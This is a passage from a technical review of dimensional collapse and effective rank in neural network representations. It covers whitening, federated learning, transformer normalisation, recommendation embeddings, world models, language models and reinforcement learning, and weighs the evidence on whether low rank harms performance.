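| SwAV | No | +0.5 to +2.5 | +1.4 |
| SimCLR | No | 0.0 to +2.8 | +0.9 |
| DINO | No | −3.6 to +3.0 | −0.1 |
| Barlow Twins | Yes | −0.4 to +0.4 | 0.0 |
| VICReg | Yes | −3.0 to +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Supervised training | No | −1.6 to +1.6 | −0.1 |

The SwAV row leaves out one run that collapsed to 13.8% without whitening and reached 77.7% with it. On average, whitening didn't help the two methods that already decorrelate their outputs, as we'd expect if it works by decorrelating. It slightly lowered accuracy in four of the six supervised comparisons. Supervised training narrows a representation to the directions that separate the classes, and whitening gives the remaining directions equal weight.

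Whitening lowered the share of variance in the largest direction, but its effects on correlation and rank were unclear, probably in part because a batch of 256 samples can't fully whiten the 512 dimensions of a ResNet-18. The gain in accuracy is therefore better established than the drop in correlation that is supposed to explain it.

Part of the gain may also come from whitening at test time. A nearest-neighbour classifier depends on distances, and whitening makes weak directions count as much as strong ones. A linear classifier can rescale the directions itself, which is consistent with its smaller gains. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth did not whiten the output of ordinary encoders after training, which would have separated the effect of whitening at test time from its effect during training.

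Training was also short, at 200 epochs. Their SimCLR model reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.2% after 1,000 epochs in Zollikofer and colleagues' experiments. Whitening improved accuracy throughout training, so some of its benefit may be faster learning, which a longer run without whitening would match.

### Uneven data in federated learning

In federated learning, several clients train copies of a network on their own data, and a server combines the copies into one global model without seeing the data. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Dimensional Collapse in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2022) divided CIFAR-100 among ten clients and varied how unevenly the classes were spread. As the split became more uneven, fewer singular values of the global model's covariance matrix stayed above a small threshold. The clients' own models showed the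 same pattern.

They explain this with a linear network. The gradient that shapes its weights is a sum with one rank-1 term per class, weighted by the class's share of the client's data. If a client has images from only five of 100 classes, the sum has rank at most 5, so few directions can grow.

Their remedy, FedDecorr, standardises the representations during each client's training and penalises the size of their correlation matrix R. They prove that, for eigenvalues λ_i,

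$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2 = \lVert R\rVert_F^2 - d.$$

The eigenvalues of R average 1, so lowering the penalty makes them more equal. Because ‖R‖²_F = d²/PR(R), a lower mean squared correlation is equivalent to a higher participation ratio of R.

Standardising hides differences in variance, so the covariance matrix could still have stayed collapsed. Shi and colleagues checked its singular values and found that the small ones fell more slowly with FedDecorr, in both the clients' models and the global one. Accuracy improved over the standard federated methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, most of all when the data were most uneven or there were more clients. That pattern fits the proposed mechanism, although harder settings also leave more room for any regulariser to help.

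### Rank and accuracy in recent tests

In an ablation in *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rank and accuracy varied together. They trained encoders on patient records with three penalties, one to equalise the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, one to push the correlations towards zero, and one to keep the main directions stable over time. The table gives the entropy effective rank of the covariance eigenvalues and the AUROC, which measures how well a linear classifier ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance).

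| Training | Effective rank | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All three penalties | 86.4 | 0.824 |
| Without the time-stability penalty | 63.7 | 0.802 |
| Without the correlation penalty | 58.9 | 0.794 |
| Without the eigenvalue penalty | 52.1 | 0.781 |
| Masked reconstruction | 51.6 | 0.764 |
| Contrastive learning | 47.9 | 0.792 |
| Supervised | 38.2 | 0.781 |

Among the four versions of the new method, those with higher rank have higher AUROC. This doesn't hold across methods, since contrastive learning has a lower rank than masked reconstruction but predicts better. The rise in rank is unsurprising because the eigenvalue penalty directly rewards it. The paper doesn't name its datasets or report the variation between runs, so its small differences in AUROC need replication.

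LeJEPA raised the rank of the embeddings less than expected from its theory. Das and Chaudhari trained an encoder with SIGReg, LeJEPA's penalty, on Tiny ImageNet and computed the participation ratio of the covariance matrix of its 64-dimensional embeddings on 10,000 new images. The ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200, against a target of 64. Their own stricter penalty, which separately controls the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, gave 49 to 53.

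On 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over three runs, SIGReg reached 78.92% accuracy and the stricter penalty reached 81.00%. Adding a third term, which moved the embeddings closer to LeJEPA's target of an isotropic Gaussian by making their lengths independent of their directions, lowered accuracy to 79.98%.

The proposed explanation is that when the views of an image disagree about its direction, a shorter vector lowers the matching loss, so ambiguous images get short vectors. Forcing length and direction to be independent removes that useful information. The accuracy and participation-ratio results come from different datasets and embedding widths, so they don't show that the higher rank caused the gain.

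SIGReg's accuracy on the 100 classes also varied by up to 7.7 points depending on the penalty's weight, which weakens the claim that LeJEPA needs little tuning. PolarReg, the final version of the new penalty, reached 76.7% on the full ImageNet with a ViT-B trained for 400 epochs. DINO and iBOT, which prevent collapse without a decorrelation penalty, reached 78.2% and 79.8% with the same architecture and number of epochs.

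## Which architectural changes keep more dimensions in use?

Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, do the most to keep a deep network from collapsing. How well they work depends on where the normalisation layers are placed. Adding a second weight matrix to each block and making the block wider in the middle also help. Most of the direct evidence comes from untrained networks. Trained networks with higher rank often perform better, but some changes have raised rank and made the model worse.

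### Attention on its own

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, show why repeated averaging makes the tokens of an attention-only network alike so quickly. The weights in each average depend on the vectors themselves. As the tokens become more alike, so do their weights, and the next average brings the tokens closer still. If R₀ is the initial distance between the tokens and a single shared vector, then after L layers

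$$R_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, R_0^{\,3^L},$$

where c grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads. With c = 1 and R₀ = 0.1, the limit is 0.001 after one layer and one billionth after two.

The theorem guarantees collapse only when the weights are small and the tokens start close together, but in experiments on three standard models, the attention layers on their own collapsed quickly both before and after training. After full collapse, all tokens in a text have the same vector. That vector can still differ between texts, so a covariance matrix built from one token per text can have rank greater than one.

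Dong and colleagues showed that networks with skip connections avoid this collapse for some weight settings. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, makes the stronger claim that adding attention's output to its input raises the rank of almost every rank-deficient token matrix, even without an MLP.

"Almost every" means all but a set of measure zero, and the rank-deficient matrices form such a set, so the theorem may fail for some of them. One exception is a text whose tokens are all identical. They stay identical because averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged and an MLP applies the same function to each token separately. The theorem also concerns ordinary rank, which counts a direction however little variance it carries. Skip connections do counteract collapse, but this theorem gives little information about how many directions stay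 in substantial use.

According to Dong and colleagues, MLPs only slow the collapse, by stretching the differences between tokens, and layer normalisation has no effect on it. Cirrincione proves more precisely that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation preserves the exact number of dimensions that the differences between tokens span. This result also concerns ordinary rank, but the position of the normalisation layer has a large effect on effective rank.

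Another option is to change attention itself. In *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues describe a trade-off. Attention that mixes distant tokens quickly loses effective rank, while attention restricted to nearby tokens keeps rank but cuts off context. They add a side path that couples neighbouring tokens and passes some information over long distances. On texts eight times as long as those in training, their model beat two modified forms of attention by about 30% and 50%. This gain shows that the design is useful, but not that higher rank is the reason.

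### Skip connections and the position of normalisation

Everett studied feed-forward blocks without attention, using the Jacobian from the network's input to its output. A single block's Jacobian is I + J, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and J comes from the branch, the path through the weights and the activation function. A product of many J matrices loses rank, but I has full rank, so adding it restores much of what the branches lose. Everett showed this in an untrained 48-block network with a skip connection only at every fourth block. The entropy effective rank, computed from the Jacobian's singular values, fell between skip connections and rose sharply at each one.

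How much rank survives depends on the size of J relative to I. Most current transformers use Pre-Norm, which normalises each branch's input. The branches all add vectors of about the same length, each nearly perpendicular to the running total. With ReLU and standard initial weights, the squared length of the total after ℓ blocks is proportional to 1 + ℓ/2. Normalisation divides each branch's input by this growing length, so later branches respond less to changes in the total. By this formula, J shrinks to 43% of its initial size by the tenth block and 14% by the hundredth. Later blocks therefore remove little rank, and the effective rank levels off.

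The original transformer used Post-Norm, which normalises the total after each addition. The total never grows, J stays as large as in the first block, and the effective rank falls towards zero with depth.

Each Post-Norm step removes one direction from the Jacobian, because normalising a vector makes the output insensitive to changes in the vector's length. This explains little of the collapse in effective rank. When Everett kept that direction by treating the length as a constant in the derivative, the effective rank still collapsed, differing from the original result by at most 0.4% of the width.

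Everett tested whether rank at initialization predicts how well a network trains, using networks 256 dimensions wide on CIFAR-10. The experiments varied the depth and the scale of the initial weights, and kept the best accuracy over a range of learning rates. With Pre-Norm, the Jacobian's effective rank started above 20% of the width in every setting, and every network trained. With Post-Norm, it started as low as 1% to 2% of the width in deep networks with large initial weights, and their accuracy dropped towards chance. Milder collapse reduced accuracy by several percentage points.

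The two maps match closely, but depth and weight scale affect other things besides rank, so the test doesn't isolate rank as the cause. Everett also calls the test coarse, because a shallow network can already do well on CIFAR-10. It can identify networks that fail to train, but it can't show whether a deep network with more rank would beat one with less.

A block whose J is tiny preserves rank because it hardly changes the running total, but for the same reason it computes little that later blocks can build on. In the extreme case, the network behaves like a sum of shallow networks. Everett links this to the finding that developers can remove single deep layers from trained Pre-Norm language models with little loss. Multiplying each branch by 1/√L in a network of L blocks would make the initial rank independent of depth, but many large models leave the branches unscaled.

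### Two weight matrices and a wide middle

The second matrix in each branch, applied after the activation function, stops the branches from all adding vectors that share a direction. Everett measured the effect in an untrained ReLU network with 512 blocks and 256 dimensions. With one matrix per block, a single direction held nearly all of the representations' squared length, and the effective rank fell to about 2. With two matrices, the top direction held 70%, and the effective rank stayed near half the width.

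Despite this large difference in rank, the one-matrix and two-matrix networks with normalisation at the branch input reached CIFAR-10 accuracies within a point of each other at every depth up to 1,000. The dominant direction is the mean over inputs. Everett's measure includes this mean and correlation subtracts it, so the inputs could still differ in many directions. Without normalisation, one-matrix networks became untrainable at a depth of about 50 and two-matrix networks at about 100, but Everett attributes this to activations growing too large.

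The wide middle layer helps keep the branch's Jacobian from losing rank. ReLU passes on changes only in units whose input is positive, which is about half of them for any given example. If the first matrix maps d dimensions to m hidden units, about m/2 units respond to a small change, and they can cover all d input directions only if m is at least about 2d.

Meeting that threshold is not enough, because some directions may pass through almost unchanged while others nearly vanish. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, gives the range of the squared singular values of the part of the first matrix that remains active. For ReLU, scaled so that their average is 1, they are:

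| Hidden units per input dimension | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (half of all directions) | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.3 |

The usual fourfold expansion therefore keeps every direction, though the squared gain of the strongest direction is about 34 times that of the weakest. The smooth activations GELU and SiLU need slightly more width to reach the threshold, about 2.2 and 2.6 times the input dimension. These results are for random weights. In a trained GPT-2 Medium, Everett confirmed one assumption behind the calculation, that the two matrices of a block are largely unaligned, except in a few extreme directions.

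Cirrincione derives a smaller minimum width, 2d − r, where r is the rank of the attention output. This width ranges from d, when the attention heads' outputs together span all d dimensions, to almost 2d, when their outputs all lie in the same few directions. It is still a conjecture that specialised heads overlap in this way, and the bound again concerns ordinary rank.

### Feed-forward layers during training

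In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) tracked the participation ratio of the covariance matrix of feed-forward hidden units throughout training. They computed it just before and just after the activation function, treating every token in a batch as a sample. Their main model was a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, trained on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better.

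The activation function consistently raised the participation ratio. In this model, each of the 3,072 hidden units computes a weighted sum of the same 768 inputs before the activation, so together the units can vary in at most 768 directions. The activation is nonlinear, which removes this limit, and the median participation ratio across layers was 1,002 after it. The extra directions are new functions of the same 768 inputs, and the second matrix compresses them back to 768 dimensions, so they don't all reach the next layer.

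Normalisation had the largest effect. The table gives the median participation ratio after the activation, at the end of training. Mix-LN uses Post-Norm in some layers and Pre-Norm in the others.

| Hidden units | Pre-Norm | Mix-LN | Post-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 292 | 137 | 95 |
| 3,072 | 1,002 | 274 | 240 |
| 6,144 | 1,822 | 233 | 71 |

With Pre-Norm, wider layers used more directions, but with Post-Norm, the widest layer used fewer than the narrowest. This agrees with Everett's results for untrained networks, though Everett measured sensitivity to the input rather than variance across tokens.

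Perplexity differed by only about 4% (2.71 with Pre-Norm and 2.83 with Post-Norm), even though the participation ratio differed fourfold at the standard width. But in a LLaMA-style model with 71 million parameters, Post-Norm had the best perplexity (33.6, against 34.2 for Pre-Norm) and higher participation ratios in the deeper layers. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version, Mix-LN became unstable after 7,000 steps, while Pre-Norm trained normally.

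The best activation function depended on whether the model had normalisation layers. GELU beat ReLU in the standard GPT-2, with a perplexity of 2.71 against 2.77, and ended with a higher participation ratio. When Jha and Reagen removed the normalisation layers, the early layers of the GELU model stayed confined to a few directions and its perplexity rose to 3.22. Without normalisation, ReLU multiplied the participation ratio of the first two layers by 20 to 300 and reached a perplexity of 2.99, closing about half the gap to the normalised model.

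In two other experiments, a higher participation ratio did not mean better performance. In models without normalisation layers, the researchers constrained the feed-forward weights in different ways. Fixing the length of the weight vectors raised the participation ratio above 600 but gave a perplexity of 3.12, worse than the unconstrained model's 3.08. Limiting each matrix's largest singular value gave a ratio of about 200 and a better perplexity of 3.00. In MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, the combination of activations with the highest participation ratio reached 66.99% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while another with a lower ratio reached 67.86%. Jha and Reagen write that the combination with the highest ratio was also the most accurate, which these results contradict.

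They nevertheless propose using these measures to rank designs early in training. In normalised models, the correlation between the final participation ratio and perplexity across eight layer widths was between −0.89 and −1.00 for the four activation functions tested. But wider layers have more parameters, which could lower perplexity by itself. The measure is also sensitive to sampling. With only half the tokens in each batch, the participation ratio after the activation changed by 30%, and its correlation with the loss over training dropped to −0.24.

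Position encoding was also associated with higher rank. A GPT-2 with rotary position encoding, which builds the distance between tokens into attention, had higher participation ratios in the middle and deep layers than one with no position encoding. It also had lower perplexity (15.2 against 16.8). Word order information helps a model predict text regardless of rank, so this comparison is weak evidence of what rank contributes.

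Changing the optimizer affected the spectrum as much as many architectural choices did. AdamW, the usual optimizer, scales the update for each weight separately. Muon adjusts the update for a whole matrix so that the update's singular values are nearly equal, and Dion uses a related method. In a 350-million-parameter GPT-2, perplexity was 33.2 with AdamW, 27.7 with Dion and 25.7 with Muon. The order was the same in smaller models.

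Under AdamW, the early layers collapsed before the activation. The activation then raised their participation ratio by a large factor, but it stayed below Muon's. A large increase across the activation can therefore be a sign of collapse before it. Dion had the highest ratios in the early layers and Muon had the highest in the middle layers, where ranking the optimizers by ratio gave the same order as ranking them by perplexity. Muon may train these models faster and widen the spectrum only as a by-product, and no experiment here changed the spectrum while holding the rest of the optimizer fixed.

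### Embedding tables in recommendation models

Models that predict whether a user will click on an advertisement take categorical fields such as city, device type and advertiser as input. Each field has an embedding table with one learned vector for every value. The vectors are often only about 10 numbers long, and Guo, Pan and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Embedding Collapse When Scaling Up Recommendation Models* that lengthening them brought little or no improvement. The tables of longer vectors had collapsed, with a few large singular values and many tiny ones.

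They trace this to feature interaction, the part of the model that combines fields. The simplest version, a factorization machine (FM), adds up the dot products of every pair of active vectors. The gradient of e₁·e₂ with respect to e₁ is e₂, so training moves each vector along the vectors of its partners. A device-type field with three values has only three vectors, so it can push its partners in only three directions. More generally, a collapsed table pushes its partners mostly along its own few strong directions, which spreads the collapse to them.

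A field with few distinct values makes its partners' updates uneven across directions but doesn't strictly confine them, because other fields can supply the missing directions. Guo and colleagues isolated this effect in a three-field model by freezing two of the embedding tables and training the third. The trained table collapsed when one of the frozen fields had fewer values than the embedding vectors had dimensions.

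Guo and colleagues tested two ways of suppressing the interaction. In one test, they added a penalty to DCNv2, a widely used click model, that kept the matrices between fields from shrinking any direction. In the other, they replaced the interaction with an ordinary MLP on the concatenated vectors. Both models had less collapsed tables, but they overfitted, and their accuracy on new data did not improve with size. Guo and colleagues instead propose keeping the interaction and giving the model several independent sets of tables, each with its own interaction module. This reduced collapse and let a range of models improve as they grew.

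Putting a full learned matrix between each pair of fields may also keep more dimensions in use. *Towards Unifying Feature Interaction Models for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) compares FM with a variant that does this. On Criteo, a standard dataset of advertising clicks, the variant's embedding tables had larger and more balanced singular values than FM's. This is plausibly because, when a field's embeddings span only a few directions, each matrix can map them to different directions for each field it is paired with.

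Many click models also contain an MLP, in parallel with the interaction module or stacked on its output. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models*, argue that the MLP helps partly by counteracting collapse. They trained FM and CrossNet, which combines more than two fields at a time, with and without an MLP. They joined the vectors of all fields for 50,000 validation examples into a matrix and computed the entropy effective rank from its singular values.

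| Model | Effective rank, Avazu | AUC, Avazu | Effective rank, Criteo | AUC, Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 89 | 0.7848 | 70 | 0.8025 |
| FM, parallel MLP | 167 | 0.7927 | 182 | 0.8137 |
| FM, stacked MLP | 161 | 0.7893 | 73 | 0.8050 |
| CrossNet | 105 | 0.7885 | 162 | 0.8118 |
| CrossNet, parallel MLP | 163 | 0.7930 | 169 | 0.8134 |
| CrossNet, stacked MLP | 170 | 0.7934 | 187 | 0.8138 |

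The six models fall in the same order by rank as by AUC on Criteo, and in almost the same order on Avazu. But every MLP also adds parameters and new ways to combine fields, so the table can't show how much of the AUC gain came from higher rank. On Criteo, stacking an MLP on FM raised AUC by 0.0025 while rank barely changed, so that gain must have come mostly from something else.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that an MLP adds gradient directions that the interaction lacks. On Avazu, the gradients reaching FM's tables were concentrated in about 30 directions, and a parallel MLP spread them over many more. This explanation is incomplete, because a parallel network without activation functions also flattened the spectrum. At each training step, such a linear network pushes all the vectors of a field along the same line, so it can't directly supply many new directions.

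Li, Sang and colleagues (2024), in *From Collapse to Stability*, combined up to six parallel MLPs on Criteo and found that performance fell as the number grew. They measured collapse by the share of each weight matrix's singular values above a fixed threshold, with a lower share meaning more collapse. In the best of the six networks, the share dropped from 32% in the first layer to under 7% in a later one, and a network trained alone had a higher share in every layer. Because the threshold is fixed, shrinking all the weights in a matrix can also lower the share, so part of the difference may reflect the size of the weights rather than the number of directions they use.

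## When does a low-dimensional representation do harm?

A low-dimensional representation does harm when a later task needs directions that training has discarded, or when the layer no longer separates inputs that need different outputs in its own task. Otherwise, effective rank and performance often rise and fall together, but the studies that varied training most widely found many exceptions.

### The limit on new tasks

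The argument for harm starts with the fact that a linear classifier can use only the directions its input vectors span. Garrido and colleagues cite Cover's theorem, which gives the probability that a plane can separate randomly labelled points. Suppose 100 inputs receive random yes-or-no labels. A plane through the origin can separate the two groups with probability one half if the input vectors span 50 dimensions, but with probability below one in a million if they span 25.

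A similar argument applies to regression. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and each label is coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A linear map from a 100-dimensional representation, plus a constant, can account for at most about 10% of the labels' total squared size.

Neither argument puts a firm limit on accuracy, because real labels aren't random and a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. If 1,000 classes sit at equal intervals around a circle, two directions are enough for perfect accuracy. But neighbouring classes are then only 0.36 degrees apart, so a little noise causes errors. A low rank therefore harms a new task mainly by leaving less room between classes. In the tunnel effect, for example, accuracy on unfamiliar classes fell in the same layers as numerical rank.

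### RankMe as a predictor

Garrido and colleagues tested whether rank predicts accuracy across 110 ResNet-50 encoders, trained on ImageNet using five self-supervised methods with varying loss weights, temperatures, learning rates and weight decay. They computed RankMe, the entropy effective rank of the singular values of the uncentred projector output, and compared it with the accuracy of linear classifiers on the encoder's output. The test covered ImageNet and ten other datasets.

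Among runs of the same method, those with higher RankMe were usually more accurate, including on datasets the encoder had never seen. RankMe can therefore help choose settings when there are no labels. Accuracy was on average less than half a point lower for the runs with the highest RankMe than for the runs chosen with ImageNet's labels. RankMe on ImageNet also predicted RankMe on the other datasets, with correlations above 0.99.

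High rank was necessary for good accuracy in these experiments but not sufficient. The best VICReg encoder for recognising car models did not have the highest rank, and some runs reached full rank with poor accuracy. The researchers had to cap the rank they would accept when the projector had 8,192 outputs and the encoder only 2,048, because the outputs of a nonlinear projector can span more dimensions than the encoder has.

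The comparison only works between runs of the same method, so it can't be used to choose among published models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested measures for this purpose on 260 vision models and six datasets. They computed RankMe on the encoder's output because public releases rarely include the projector. Intrinsic dimension, estimated from distances to nearest neighbours, predicted accuracy more reliably than the other measures, but the reliability of every measure depended on the architecture and the training objective.

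Garrido and colleagues varied rank by changing the training settings, which also affect much else about the network. Their results support rank as a predictor but don't show whether raising it would improve a given encoder.

### When fewer directions are enough

Discarding directions can help when there are few labelled examples. If a least-squares regression uses d normally distributed features and n examples, estimating the weights adds an expected error of

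$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1},$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. With 1,000 examples, 10 features add 1% to the noise and 500 features double it. If the 10 features contain everything the task needs, the other 490 are a cost. A later task that needs one of the 490 will suffer, so the same compression can help one task and harm another.

The random-projection experiments of Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov showed that image and text classifiers can work with far fewer dimensions than they have. Reducing BERT's 768 dimensions to 512 even raised accuracy by 0.19 points, but that change is too small to interpret from one seed. In the same experiments, the vision transformer did 0.46 points better with 256 dimensions than with 512. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov attribute BERT's gain to the projection filtering out noise, which is doubtful because a random projection mixes signal and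 noise without distinguishing them.

### Two world models, opposite results

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, so that a controller can plan by comparing predicted outcomes. Two 2026 studies tried to improve LeWorldModel, a JEPA-style world model that uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, and tested it on the same four control tasks. Both improved planning, one with a lower effective rank and the other with a higher one.

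Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sub-JEPA* that SIGReg spreads embeddings over too many directions. In the Two-Room task, for example, an agent only moves around a plane, but SIGReg pushes the 192-dimensional embedding towards equal variance in every direction. Sub-JEPA instead applies SIGReg separately to small random subspaces, usually 32 of them with 6 dimensions each. A 6 by 6 covariance matrix has 21 distinct entries, so the subspaces impose 672 conditions in total. The full covariance matrix has 18,528 distinct entries, so the embedding can meet those conditions and still have very unequal variance across directions.

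| Task | LeWorldModel | Sub-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, navigation in a plane | 84.3% | 95.0% |
| OGB-Cube, moving blocks in 3D | 67.3% | 76.3% |
| PushT, pushing a block in a plane | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Reacher, a two-link arm | 82.7% | 84.0% |

The table shows the share of successful plans, averaged over six seeds. The standard deviations were about 3 to 7 points, so the gain on Reacher is within the noise. Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy effective rank of the embedding's covariance eigenvalues on 2,000 observations. The rank fell in all four tasks, and most in Two-Room and OGB-Cube, where planning improved most. That pattern fits their explanation, but four tasks are little evidence. A looser penalty also leaves the network freer to reduce its prediction error, which could improve planning regardless of the rank.

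In *SADL*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in the encoder, whose output was almost entirely a component shared by every input. Differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the vectors' total squared length at the start of training, and only 3% to 5% after one epoch. The projector's batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each batch, so a loss computed after it has no gradient along the shared component. The projector's output can therefore look far less collapsed than the encoder's.

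SADL, short for Supply And Demand Loss, compares the two layers. "Demand" here means the variation that the penalty on the projector's output asks for, which needn't match what the task requires. The demand q, between 0 and 1, is high when the projector's output satisfies its penalty and varies in many directions. The supply k is the smaller of two scores, one for how widely the encoder's output varies and one for how much of that variation reaches the projector's output. The added loss is

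$$S = \left[\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{q+\epsilon}{k+\epsilon}\right)\right]^2,$$

where ε is a small constant. The loss is zero whenever supply meets demand.

The next table gives results for LeWorldModel trained on all four tasks together for one epoch. Effective rank here is a soft count based on the centred covariance matrix of the encoder output.

| Training | Effective rank | Share of squared length that differs between inputs | Success |
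|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 0.01% | 21.5% |
| No penalty against collapse | 69.4 | below 0.0001% | 24.1% |
| SIGReg | 14.5 | 3.3% | 31.9% |
| SIGReg and SADL | 52.7 | 98.6% | 65.0% |

The network with the highest rank had collapsed completely. Its remaining variation was numerical noise spread over many directions, and any measure that ignores the size of the variation will count those directions. An untrained network also had a higher rank than the one trained with SIGReg but performed worse.

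The two studies are compatible if rank matters mostly when a low rank means the network has stopped distinguishing its inputs. SADL repaired encoders in that state, while Sub-JEPA started from models that already averaged about 80% success. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differ and SADL changed the shared component as well as the rank.

Once SADL had repaired the encoder, higher rank no longer corresponded to better control. VISReg, a different penalty, gave the projector's output a lower effective rank than SIGReg did (37.7 against 50.9) but achieved a higher success rate (71.6% against 63.0%). Reducing SIGReg's weight raised its success rate to 71.6% too, so the gap in success came from tuning.

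### Language models: rank of the weights and of the activations

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style language models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They varied the amount of training text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. For each model they computed the entropy effective rank of the singular values of the unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the last hidden vector into a score for every token.

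The rank of a weight matrix can differ greatly from the rank of the activations. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the rank of both the unembedding matrix and the final-layer activations. The activations had a higher effective rank, which varied little between training settings and showed little correlation with the rank of the matrix. Neither rank reliably predicted performance.

The best models often had a high unembedding rank, but models with similar losses could have very different ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank varied from 40% to 80% of the maximum. As batch size increased, the rank kept rising, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. In the image classifiers of Galanti and colleagues, however, stronger weight decay lowered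 the rank of the weights. A comparison that lets batch size or weight decay vary can therefore produce a link between rank and performance, or hide one.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a case in which earlier researchers had blamed low rank for harm. Small models in the Pythia family get worse late in training, just as the unembedding rank drops. They trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as the 14-million-parameter Pythia, except for the arrangement of its attention layers. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained with small batches on less text, had a much lower rank and still showed no late rise in loss.

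Low rank did seem to matter when the weights were stored at lower numerical precision. Some of the smallest models had a good loss before this compression despite their very low rank, but performed much worse after it. Rounding errors could plausibly swamp the weak directions that such a model still relies on.

Activation rank can rise as a model degrades. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) compares training runs that share an early phase and then diverge. When the later training data contained duplicates, RankMe rose by 96 to 109, compared with about 2 in healthy runs. The value also depended heavily on the measure used. On the same activations from a healthy model with 1,024 dimensions, an effective rank computed from the covariance matrix was 1.06, while RankMe was 120. Rescaling every token's vector to the same size raised the covariance-based value to 309. Without rescaling, that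 value was already so close to its minimum of 1 that a monitor using it could not have detected a meaningful fall.

### Feature rank in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers a better test of causation because researchers have tried to raise the representation's rank and observed the effects. In value-based methods, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. Its training targets are partly its own earlier estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

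Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rank of the last hidden layer as the smallest number of singular values that add up to 99% of the total. In networks trained on recorded Atari games, the rank often fell to between 20 and 100 out of 512, and scores usually fell with it. The collapse disappeared when they trained on observed returns, which suggested that it was caused by bootstrapping, where a network learns from its own earlier estimates. They argue that each round of training favours a slightly simpler network, and the losses of rank accumulate because the next round copies that network's estimates.

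Kumar and colleagues then penalised the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. With a small set of recorded gameplay, the penalty improved the standard algorithm, DQN, on all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, a method designed for recorded data, on 11 of 16. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised the median score of one algorithm by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom.

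Besides raising rank, the penalty can shrink the features, as DeCov can, because halving every feature cuts the penalty by three quarters. Smaller features can keep the value estimates from growing, which might account for some of the improvement.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, repeated the measurements over a much wider range of settings. Rank and scores were correlated with one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, but the correlation disappeared across the wider range. Some agents with collapsed features matched the best scores, and some with high rank did badly.

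Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final rank by about 67 on average without reliably improving scores. A strong auxiliary loss prevented rank collapse but made the agents worse. Agents that imitated the recorded actions had a much higher rank than DQN but lower scores.

They also compared runs above and below a chosen rank. On the game Gravitar, ReLU networks with above-median rank had normalised scores 1.15 higher than the rest, while the difference for tanh networks was 0.19. They describe this as emulating an intervention, but they acknowledge that it only sorts runs that also differ in other ways. For example, the runs differ in the number of dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input. A layer with 512 units, 400 of them dead, can't have a rank above 112. High learning rates produced more dead units, lower rank and, in extreme cases, poor scores. Performance suffered only when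 the rank was severely low.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, followed 612 training runs on simulated robots. Some value networks lost much of their entropy effective rank, and more than three quarters of their units went dormant (nearly inactive), yet the robots' returns kept improving. The runs that failed were the ones whose value estimates grew quickly.

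Bu and colleagues compared early warnings by using measurements from the first fifth of training to predict which runs would fail. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Early measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Falling rank was about as good a warning as growing value estimates. But in 24 runs logged more closely, rank departed from its usual level in only 14, typically 500 steps after the value estimates did. That order suggests that falling rank is a symptom rather than a cause. Collapse still isn't harmless, because periodically resetting the collapsed networks led to higher returns in all six paired comparisons.

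### Separating cause from symptom

A convincing test would change the rank and hold the training loss, layer width and tuning effort fixed. Each group of networks would need its own search over learning rates and penalty weights, with the same budget, because one change to a penalty weight erased the gap between SIGReg and VISReg. A control group should receive every effect of the intervention except the change in rank. For the penalty of Kumar and colleagues, the control would shrink the features by the same amount but keep the ratios between singular values unchanged.

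If low rank does harm by slowing down learning, comparing networks at equal training loss will hide that harm, so the same networks should also be compared after an equal number of training steps.

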